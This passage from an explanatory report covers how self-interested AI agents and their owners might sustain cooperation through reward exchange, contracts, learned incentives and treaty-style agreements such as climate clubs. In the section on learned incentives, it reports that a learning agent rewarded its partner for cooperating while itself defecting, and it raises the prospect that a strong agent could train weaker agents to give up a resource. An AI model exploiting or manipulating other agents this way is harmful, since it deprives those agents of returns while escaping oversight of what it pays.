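In the two-harvester example, the cap of 3 fails this test. The weak harvester gains 5 and the strong one loses 7, so even if the weak harvester handed over its whole gain, the strong one would still be 2 short. A payment moves return from one agent to another without changing the total. Some payment can therefore leave every agent at least as well off as before if, and only if,

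sum of returns with the constraint ≥ sum of returns without it.

In Sun and colleagues' apple simulations, payments probably couldn't have persuaded a defector to comply, because the other four agents together would gain less from its compliance than it would lose. With the diminishing reward, they would gain 2.8 apples and the defector would lose 222.8. With the quota, they would gain 34.8 and the defector would lose 78.6.

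Letting only the strong harvester work raises the total reward from 29 to 36. The strong harvester gains 11 and the weak one loses 4, so both can accept the arrangement if the strong harvester pays the weak one between 4 and 11.

| Arrangement | Strong | Weak | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 25 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Cap of 3 each | 18 | 9 | **0.83** |
| Strong works alone, pays 4 | **32** | 4 | 0.61 |
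| Strong works alone, pays 9 | 27 | 9 | 0.75 |
| Strong works alone, pays 11 | 25 | **11** | 0.81 |

With a payment of 9, the weak harvester gets the same amount as under the cap, and the strong one gets 27 instead of 18. So a designer who wants to help the weak harvester can do better by raising the sum and sharing it than by restraining the strong harvester. But nothing described so far leads the two to agree on 9. If they agree on 4, all the gain goes to the strong harvester, and equality is slightly lower than with no rule.

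### Reward exchange

Willis and colleagues propose a contract that requires the agents to agree on only one number. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its return and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

Rᵢ′ = s × Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ.

Reward exchange resembles training an agent to care about the others, except that the apples or money actually change hands. An owner who cares only about its own income then has a reason to want the other agents to do well.

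In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, a player who defects gains 1 and deprives the other of 3. After the exchange, the defector keeps only a share s of its gain, and it loses the share 1 − s that it would have received of the other's 3. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

3(1 − s) ≥ s, that is, if s ≤ 3/4.

Willis and colleagues call 3/4 the game's self-interest level, the largest share of their rewards that players can keep while cooperation is still a best reply to whatever the other does. At exactly 3/4, each player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If they hand over slightly more than a quarter, cooperation becomes dominant. When both cooperate, the two payments cancel, so each player still ends up with 3.

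Agents in larger groups have to share more of their rewards. If the benefit of 3 from each player's cooperation is split evenly among the other players, the self-interest level is 3/(n + 2), which is 3/5 for three players and 1/4 for ten. The level is at least 1/n in any game that meets Willis and colleagues' definition of a social dilemma, because at 1/n every agent receives an equal share of the total and so wants the total to be as large as possible.

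Equal exchange can be wasteful when agents affect only some of the others. Suppose ten players stand in a circle and each one's cooperation benefits only the next player. Only that next player needs to give the cooperator a share, and everyone can keep 3/4 of their own return. Willis and colleagues describe such arrangements with a transfer matrix, in which the entry tᵢⱼ is the share of agent i's return that goes to agent j, and each row adds to 1. They use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the matrix that maximises the smallest share any agent keeps of its own return. The program has to check every combination of choices, so it soon becomes slow. In one test it took 86 seconds for 17 players, and each further player roughly tripled the time.

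### What a strong agent pays

The formula for reward exchange can also be written as

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − (1 − s) × (Rᵢ − the others' average return).

An agent that earns more than the others pays a fixed fraction of the difference, and an agent that earns less receives the same fraction of its shortfall. Equally strong agents that behave alike pay nothing on balance, but a stronger agent pays every time.

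If the two harvesters share everything equally, the strong one works alone and each gets 18, half of the total reward of 36. The strong harvester would refuse, because it earns 25 with no contract. A milder exchange, in which each harvester keeps a larger share s of its own reward, doesn't solve the problem. When the strong harvester puts in 6 units of effort, the weak one's first unit earns it about 3 and reduces the strong one's reward by about 6. The weak harvester stays out only if 3s ≤ 6(1 − s), or s ≤ 2/3. The table shows the result when each harvester makes its best reply under the exchange.

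| Share each keeps | Strong effort | Weak effort | Strong, after exchange | Weak, after exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no exchange) | 5 | 2 | **25** | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.1 | 1.7 | 24.3 | 6.1 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 23.8 | 8.3 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 0 | 18 | **18** |

An exchange level of 2/3 produces the highest possible total, but the strong harvester earns 1 less than it does without a contract. It also loses at every other level, so it wouldn't sign any contract of this form.

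Unequal shares solve the problem if the strong harvester hands over a quarter of its return and the weak one hands over half. The weak harvester would then keep 1.5 of the 3 it could earn from a first unit of effort. That effort would also reduce the strong one's return by 6, and the weak one would lose its quarter share of that, which is also 1.5, so it has no reason to start harvesting. The strong harvester ends up with 27 and the weak one with 9, so both would sign.

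Willis and colleagues discuss fairness in a prisoner's dilemma where one player's payoffs are three times the other's. Mutual cooperation earns the players 9 and 3, and mutual defection earns them 3 and 1. For cooperation to be a best reply for both, each player can keep at most half of its own payoff. The favoured player needs to give the other only 1/18 of its payoff to make cooperating worthwhile for the other, but it would prefer to defect if it kept the remaining 4/9 of its payoff. If it gives the other player that 4/9 too, both end up with 6 when they cooperate.

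The favoured player would still sign, since 6 is more than 3, but it could object that it produced most of the total. Willis and colleagues suggest giving the remainder to a neutral party, which they call the lawyer, to divide among the players who cooperated. The final payoffs could then be 8 and 4. This preserves the incentives but requires a third party that both players trust.

### Thresholds in learned games

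Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, estimated the self-interest level of games too complex to solve on paper. They trained agents on three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments. They started with one agent and gradually added the others, without reward sharing, so that the group could learn selfish habits. Then, in nine steps, they lowered the share of its own reward that each agent kept, until all agents received an equal share of the group's reward. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes, and they repeated the procedure five times. Their estimate is the largest kept share at which the group's total reward was not significantly below the best total they measured.

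The table gives average totals for groups of seven near the two thresholds. In Commons Harvest, agents can strip apple patches bare. Clean Up is the river-cleaning game from earlier sections.

| Share each agent keeps | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | **540** | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | **4,613** |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |

The estimated self-interest level is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up. At 0.29, each agent gives away 71% of its apples, about 12% to each of the other six agents. In one recorded run of Clean Up, an agent learned to clean all the time. It harvested nothing and got all its apples from the other agents.

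Reward exchange did not help in the third game, Externality Mushrooms, where five agents choose between mushrooms that feed only the eater and mushrooms that feed others too. Every mushroom eaten makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent eventually benefits from eating the kind that feeds everyone. The group also did best when one agent behaved selfishly. Willis and colleagues conclude that the game is not a social dilemma under their definition.

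These thresholds depend partly on the agents' starting habits. Agents that had trained alone also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more of their own reward than the estimated threshold, though more slowly. In Commons Harvest, the seven agents together never collected as much as one agent could alone. With equal shares, they would all have been better off if one had harvested while the other six stayed in an empty corner. The two harvesters likewise do best when only one of them works.

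Willis and colleagues gave the agents equal abilities and set the share for them, so the experiments do not test whether a strong agent would agree to it. The researchers leave unequal agents, perhaps with different shares for different types, to future work. They also suggest that fishing nations could exchange part of their profits to reduce overfishing. If each nation kept 29% of its profits, the one with the most profitable fleet would lose 71% of its lead over the others' average, so it would need a large increase in fish stocks to make the exchange worthwhile.

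### Contracts that anyone can veto

An agent can also offer payment for particular behaviour. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game starts. The contract specifies payments between agents for each situation and combination of actions, and it can include a payment on signing. It takes effect only if every agent accepts. The agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes what they earn.

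In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract could require a defector to pay the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator would then earn 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, and cooperating with a defector would earn 1.5, more than the 1 from defecting. Cooperation becomes the dominant strategy, so both players sign and cooperate, and neither pays the fine.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if one agent makes the proposal and can write a sufficiently detailed contract, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible sum of returns. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one that doesn't rely on threats an agent would not want to carry out. In the proof, the contract fines any departure from the best joint plan so heavily that no agent departs from it. The proposer then sets the signing payments so that each of the others ends up with exactly what it would get by refusing.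 The proposer receives

highest possible sum − what the others would earn without a contract.

For the two harvesters, the proposer gets 36 − 4 = 32 if it is the strong one and 36 − 25 = 11 if it is the weak one. The weak harvester's return is 4 or 11 depending only on who makes the offer, and the predicted payment is not 9 in either case. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unfair. A designer can limit the payments, but this may reduce the total return.

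Giving several agents a turn to propose can prevent the best outcome. An agent may behave badly before its rival's turn in order to raise what it would earn by refusing, so that the rival has to offer it more. In the harvester example, the weak harvester would want to appear able to harvest a lot.

The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents. In one game, slow cars approach a point where two lanes merge, with an ambulance behind them. Each time step of delay reduces the ambulance's reward by 100 and a car's by 1. The cars lose reward by letting the ambulance through, so they would never agree to it without payment. The ambulance can offer to pay each car according to how far back the car waits. Contracts clearly raised the total reward in this game. Payment should work in a case like this because the ambulance gains far more than the cars lose.

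In the larger Clean Up games, a standard learning algorithm had trouble finding good contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore first trained the agents on random contracts, so that they learned the value of each one, and then trained them to propose and accept contracts. With this method, contracts almost always did at least as well as a central controller trained on the group's total reward. But in the second stage of training, only two of the other agents, sampled at random, had a say in whether a contract took effect, so in the eight-agent games a proposal could take effect even if it hurt one of the other five. The published results are group totals, so it's unclear whether every agent gained.

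### Agents that learn to pay

Contracts need a list of possible terms, which Christoffersen and colleagues wrote by hand for each game. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) let agents learn what to reward. Each agent, called LIO, has a policy for acting and a separate incentive function that rewards the other agents based on their actions.

An incentive affects behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, so training proceeds in rounds:

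1. The agents play an episode in which they give each other incentives.
2. Each agent updates its policy using the game's reward plus the incentives it received.
3. The agents play again with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to raise its own return in the second episode, minus a charge for the incentives it gave in the first.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a game where one agent has to pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, before another can leave through a door and earn 10. Ordinary learners couldn't solve it. Two LIO agents approached the best possible total of 9, and one learned to reward the other for pulling the lever. In a two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent specialised in cleaning, while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner.

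These incentives were not always real payments. Step 4 charged the giver the full amount of each incentive in the lever game, but only one ten-thousandth of it in Clean Up and nothing in the prisoner's dilemma. In the last two games, the giver was closer to editing the other agent's training reward than to paying it. In Clean Up, an owner who counts only apples would see its agent cleaning the river for almost nothing in return.

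When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while it defected. The partner ended up with the worst payoff in the original game, and the LIO agent gave up no reward of its own to provide the incentives. Yang and colleagues warn that how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others remains an open question, and they note that recipients cannot reject an incentive. A strong agent with this ability could train weak agents to leave it the resource, so it might not need to compensate them.

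### Exchanging reward differences

Fixed payments can also stop working when the stakes change. If all the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma double, the gain from defecting rises from 1 to 2, and a fine of 1.5 no longer deters it. Reward exchange avoids this problem because the shares grow with the payoffs. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposes another solution, a method called DRIVE in which agents exchange the differences between their rewards.

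An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward uᵢ to its neighbours. Neighbour j replies with the difference between its own recent average ūⱼ and that reward:

Δ = ūⱼ − uᵢ.

If only agent i reports, it adds Δ to the reward it learns from, and the neighbour subtracts Δ from its own. Suppose one player in the prisoner's dilemma keeps defecting and earns 4 while the other cooperates and earns 0. Then Δ is −4, so the defector learns from a reward of 0 and the cooperator from a reward of 4. This swap makes cooperation the better choice for both. With several neighbours, the defector uses the lowest reply, so the most exploited neighbour determines the penalty.

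Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with earlier methods in the prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game and a 12-agent apple game, with 20 runs of each. When the rewards stayed the same, a method with fixed payments did about as well as DRIVE. When the rewards grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, DRIVE generally kept the agents cooperating, while the method with fixed payments usually failed to.

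DRIVE seems badly suited to strong agents, and the theory behind it assumes all agents are alike. If the strong harvester reported its reward of 25 and the weak one replied with 4 − 25 = −21, the strong harvester would learn from a reward of 4 and the weak one from 25, even though neither had broken a rule. The exchange changes only the rewards the agents learn from, so the strong harvester would receive no compensation for holding back.

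A strong agent can also avoid the penalty by not reporting. Altmann and colleagues' analysis of two players shows that a defector that does this keeps its full payoff. They argue that it loses the benefits of later exchanges, but an agent that is usually ahead has little to gain from those. Neighbours can also send false replies and penalise an agent that has done nothing wrong.

### What makes a contract binding

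Christoffersen and colleagues' agents cannot break a contract, because the simulation changes their rewards automatically. Owners in the real world have to get each other to pay. Once the weak harvester has stayed out for a season, the strong one would rather keep all 36 than pay. If the strong one pays in advance, the weak one can take the money, harvest anyway and earn another 2.25.

Repeated dealings can solve this without outside help. Suppose the harvesters make the same deal every round, with a payment of t, and go back to having no contract as soon as either cheats. The formula from the section on repeated interaction gives

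strong harvester: δ ≥ t/11
weak harvester: δ ≥ 2.25/(t − 1.75).

| Payment t | Minimum δ, strong | Minimum δ, weak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.24 |

A payment of about 6 is the easiest to sustain. The more generous the contract is to the weak harvester, the more patient the strong one must be to keep paying. When partners change, a reputation for keeping promises could also help sustain payments, provided that future partners can find out who cheated.

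For owners who can't rely on repeated dealings or reputation, Willis and colleagues mention legal contracts, smart contracts and the programs, discussed earlier, that read each other's code. A legal contract relies on a court, which brings back the outside authority this approach was supposed to avoid. The court also needs evidence of what the agents did. A smart contract is code that makes a payment automatically when certain conditions hold. The strong harvester could deposit its payment in advance, and the code would release it at the end of the season if the weak one had stayed out. The code still needs a record of whether the weak harvester stayed out, and if the fishing or harvesting takes place outside the computer system, both owners have to trust whoever or whatever supplies that record.

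All these contracts also need a currency that the agents, or their owners, value equally. A number added to an agent's training reward is not enough, since the agent's owner can't spend it.

Outside authorities may also have reasons to forbid such a deal. If the harvesters were competing firms, the strong one would be paying its only rival to leave the market, and their customers could not block the contract.

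## How large a voluntary agreement can be

The contracts in the previous section bind everyone or nobody. A treaty on pollution or fish stocks can instead bind only the countries that sign it, while the rest still benefit. No court can force a country to sign, and a signatory can usually withdraw. Owners of AI agents would be in much the same position if no authority stood above them, so the economics of treaties gives some idea of how many would join an agreement.

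Most of this work uses a test from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983), which studies cartels, groups of firms that agree to sell less to keep the price up. Firms outside the cartel sell as much as they like at the higher price, so they earn more than the members. The economist Stigler had noticed the same thing about mergers, where the promoter gets "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation" from each firm.

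Write M(k) for what each member earns when k agents belong to the agreement, and O(k) for what each outsider earns. The agreement is stable if

Let M(k) be the payoff to a member of an agreement with k members, and O(k) the payoff to an outsider. The agreement is stable if M(k) ≥ O(k − 1), so that no member gains by leaving, and O(k) ≥ M(k + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining.

The compliance condition used earlier treats the others' behaviour as fixed. Here the remaining members can change what they do when somebody leaves, and that response can deter members from leaving.

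### Ten equal agents

Suppose each of ten agents can comply with a rule. An agent that complies gives every agent 1, including itself, and loses 2.5. None would comply alone. Members of an agreement comply only if doing so raises their combined payoff. In an agreement with k members, each member's compliance adds k to that payoff and subtracts 2.5, so they comply if there are at least three of them.

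| Members | Each member | Each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | **22.5** |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 60 |
| 10 | 7.5 | – | **75** |

A fourth member would leave, because it earns 1.5 inside the agreement and would earn 3 outside it while the other three went on complying. A member of any larger group would also gain by leaving, since it would save 2.5 and lose only 1. But in a group of three, the other two stop complying when one leaves, so the return of the one that leaves falls from 0.5 to 0. Three is therefore the only stable size for a group that complies, and it achieves 30% of the possible total. With a hundred such agents, the stable size would still be three, and the share would be 3%.

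If each member gave up 6.5 to comply instead of 2.5, compliance would be worthwhile only with at least seven members, and an agreement of seven would be stable. But the total would be 24.5 out of a possible 35, so the larger agreement adds little more than the small one did. Large agreements tend to be stable when there is little to gain from them, which economists call the paradox of cooperation.

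Models of treaties give similar results. *Strategies for the International Protection of the Environment* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1991) found that only a small number of countries decide to cooperate. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) also reached a pessimistic conclusion in two models, one of them a repeated game in which countries can renegotiate after a breach. FAO works through an example of Barrett's in which ten identical countries choose how much pollution to prevent, and three sign a treaty. Each signatory earns 4,600 and each outsider 6,200. A fourth signatory would earn only 5,600, so no outsider gains by joining. The treaty raises the world total from 38,000 to 57,200, but full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

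### Minimum participation and penalties

A treaty can specify that it takes effect only once a certain number of parties have signed. If the ten agents set that number at ten, each chooses between 7.5 with the agreement and 0 without it. Signing is also safe, because it doesn't bind an agent until the other nine have signed.

Agents may not believe the clause. If nine agents sign and the tenth refuses, the nine could earn 6.5 each by going ahead without it, and the tenth would earn 9. An agent that expects the others to go ahead will refuse. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts two schools of thought, one predicting small stable coalitions and the other a stable coalition of everyone. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference to what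 each school assumes about a departure. The optimistic school assumes that one departure makes the whole agreement collapse, and the pessimistic school assumes that the others carry on.

The members could instead penalise outsiders. Leaving a group of four or more brings a gain of 1.5, so a penalty of 1.5 or more sustains full compliance once all ten agents have joined. But if the members impose the penalty themselves, a small group may not be able to make it large enough. If each member can take 0.2 from an outsider, an agent that left the full agreement would lose 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, which is more than it would gain, so it stays. With three members the penalty is only 0.6, and outsiders don't join. They join only once there are eight members, when the penalty reaches 1.6. The agreements of three and ten are therefore both stable, and the penalty does not help the group grow from three to ten.

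### Climate clubs

The best-known proposal of this kind is the climate club. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) suggests that countries agree on a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that don't take part. A small tariff can benefit the country that charges it, because when a large buyer imports less, the price it pays falls. Members would therefore have a selfish reason to punish, unlike the agents that lose apples by boycotting. Nordhaus calls such a penalty external, since it comes from trade and not from the climate problem. The apple boycott is internal, because the agents have no other dealings to withhold.

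Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions, with carbon prices from $12.5 to $100 per ton and tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined. A simulated version of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, also lost all its members. At a carbon price of $25, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every region. At $50, a tariff of 5% achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff failed to bring in every region, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the harm from a given tariff does not.

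In one example, the other high-income countries have joined at $25 and the United States is deciding whether to join. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4% tariff, mostly because it would then charge tariffs instead of paying them.

These results assume that outsiders do not answer with tariffs of their own. Hagen and Schneider (2017), in *Boon or Bane?*, dropped this assumption. Suppose a tariff war costs a country the same amount for each opponent. A member of a club of k among N countries fights the N − k outsiders. If it left, it would fight the k − 1 remaining members. The tariffs make membership more attractive only if

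k − 1 > N − k, that is, if k > (N + 1)/2.

With ten countries, tariffs help only if the club has at least six members, and in a smaller club they drive members away. In Hagen and Schneider's simulations of the world economy, the club had to account for well above 50% of world output before tariffs helped. For most combinations of carbon price and tariff, adding tariffs to the coalition that was stable without them ended all cooperation. But a club of all countries could hold together if the tariff was high enough.

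In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) doubts that trade restrictions strong enough to work would be credible or legitimate. Nordhaus warns that using trade restrictions this way could endanger the trading system, and he presents the club as an extended example rather than a specific treaty proposal.

A club can also hurt a country that joins it. Across the regimes with tariffs, regions ended up worse off than with no agreement in 12% of cases. The main losers were South Africa and Eurasia, whose economies emit a lot of carbon for what they produce, so they have to either make expensive cuts or pay the tariffs. The strong harvester would be in the same position if a boycott forced it to accept the cap of 3.

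### Unequal members

Suppose one of the ten agents is stronger and produces so much without the rule that complying costs it 8 instead of 2.5. It earns 2 if all ten comply, so the participation condition holds. But it earns 9 if it stays out while the other nine comply. It therefore gains 7 by staying out, compared with 1.5 for an ordinary agent, so the penalty needed to keep it in the agreement is nearly five times as large.

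An agent can also be strong because the others depend on it. Suppose compliance again costs each of the ten agents 2.5, but one agent is the others' main customer and can take 1 from an outsider, while each of the other nine can take only 0.1. An ordinary agent that leaves the full agreement faces a penalty of 1.8, so it stays. If the strong agent leaves, its penalty is only 0.9, and at first it earns 8.1 instead of 7.5. But without it, the penalty on any other agent that leaves is at most 0.8. The ordinary agents then leave one by one until three remain, and the strong agent ends up with 2.7. If it can foresee this collapse, it does best to stay. Hagen and Schneider find something similar for climate clubs in *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection*, where sanctions work only if both Europe and the United States take part.

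Differences between members may enlarge an agreement without making it much more useful. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) reports that Barrett and, later, McGinty found that stable agreements can have more members and bring larger benefits when countries' costs and benefits differ. But Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 result by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which the large stable agreements depend on members that suffer little from pollution and do little to reduce it. In a model by Bourany (2024), the best club leaves out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, all fossil fuel producers, even with a 50% tariff on outsiders. The club's carbon tax is $110 per ton, compared with $130 if free-riding were not a problem.

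Payments can bring in more members, but some agents must be committed to making them. Suppose three of the ten equal agents commit to complying and to paying each of the others 1.5 for joining, which is just enough to make joining as good as staying out. All ten then comply. The seven recruits earn 9 each, and the three founders earn 4 each, up from 0.5 as a group of three. Every agent would still rather be a recruit than a founder. Similarly, Carraro and Siniscalco report in the 1993 version of their paper that payments financed by the members can extend cooperation, even to all countries, but only with some form of commitment.

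Nordhaus leaves payments out of the club because members could fight over them. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally and a majority can change the division, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the two a better deal, and any new division can be overturned by a majority in the same way.

### Getting started

Grabisch and colleagues give an example in which full agreement would last but seldom forms. Pollution harms three of four countries and leaves the fourth unaffected. If all four cooperate, their total payoff rises from 23.7 to 27.8, but before any payments the fourth country's payoff falls from 4.5 to 3.1. Without a penalty for leaving, the only stable agreements are pairs of the harmed countries. A penalty of 1.424 or more is enough to keep all four together. But the unaffected country never joins an agreement that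 others have already begun, so full agreement forms only if that country makes the first move, which happens 19% of the time in the model.

In *Does the grand coalition form?*, Heitzig (2026) models parties that can build larger agreements on top of smaller ones, where cancelling a smaller agreement also cancels everything built on it. Heitzig proves that an agreement among everyone is permanent once reached, but the proof that the parties will reach one needs further conditions, for instance that there are only three of them, that they are very impatient, or that they have little at stake in how the gains are divided. Patience helps sustain cooperation in a repeated game, but here it can hinder agreement, because patient parties can hold out for a better share. Heitzig notes that automated negotiators are in effect very patient, because they can exchange offers within seconds.

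The boycott in the apple simulations has the same gap. It might hold together the 80% majority that Sun and colleagues assume, but it does not explain how self-interested owners came to form that majority. In the ten-agent example, 80% compliance would mean eight members, five more than would join voluntarily.

A minimum-participation clause might bring in enough members for the penalty on outsiders to work. Hagen and Schneider cite a 1997 model by Barrett in which such a clause and a ban on trade with outsiders can together sustain full cooperation among identical countries. In the ten-agent example, suppose the agreement takes effect only once eight agents have signed, and each member then takes 0.2 from any outsider. The eighth signature raises each signatory's return from 0 to 5.5, and the penalty is then large enough to bring in the last two. No agent gains by waiting for the others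 to sign first, provided that seven signatories really would give up if no eighth agent signed.

This works less well if one of the ten is the strong agent that gives up 8 by complying. The other nine can form the agreement alone, but together they can take only 1.8 from the strong agent, far less than the 7 it gains by staying out. The strong agent would end up with 7.2 and each of the nine members with 6.5.
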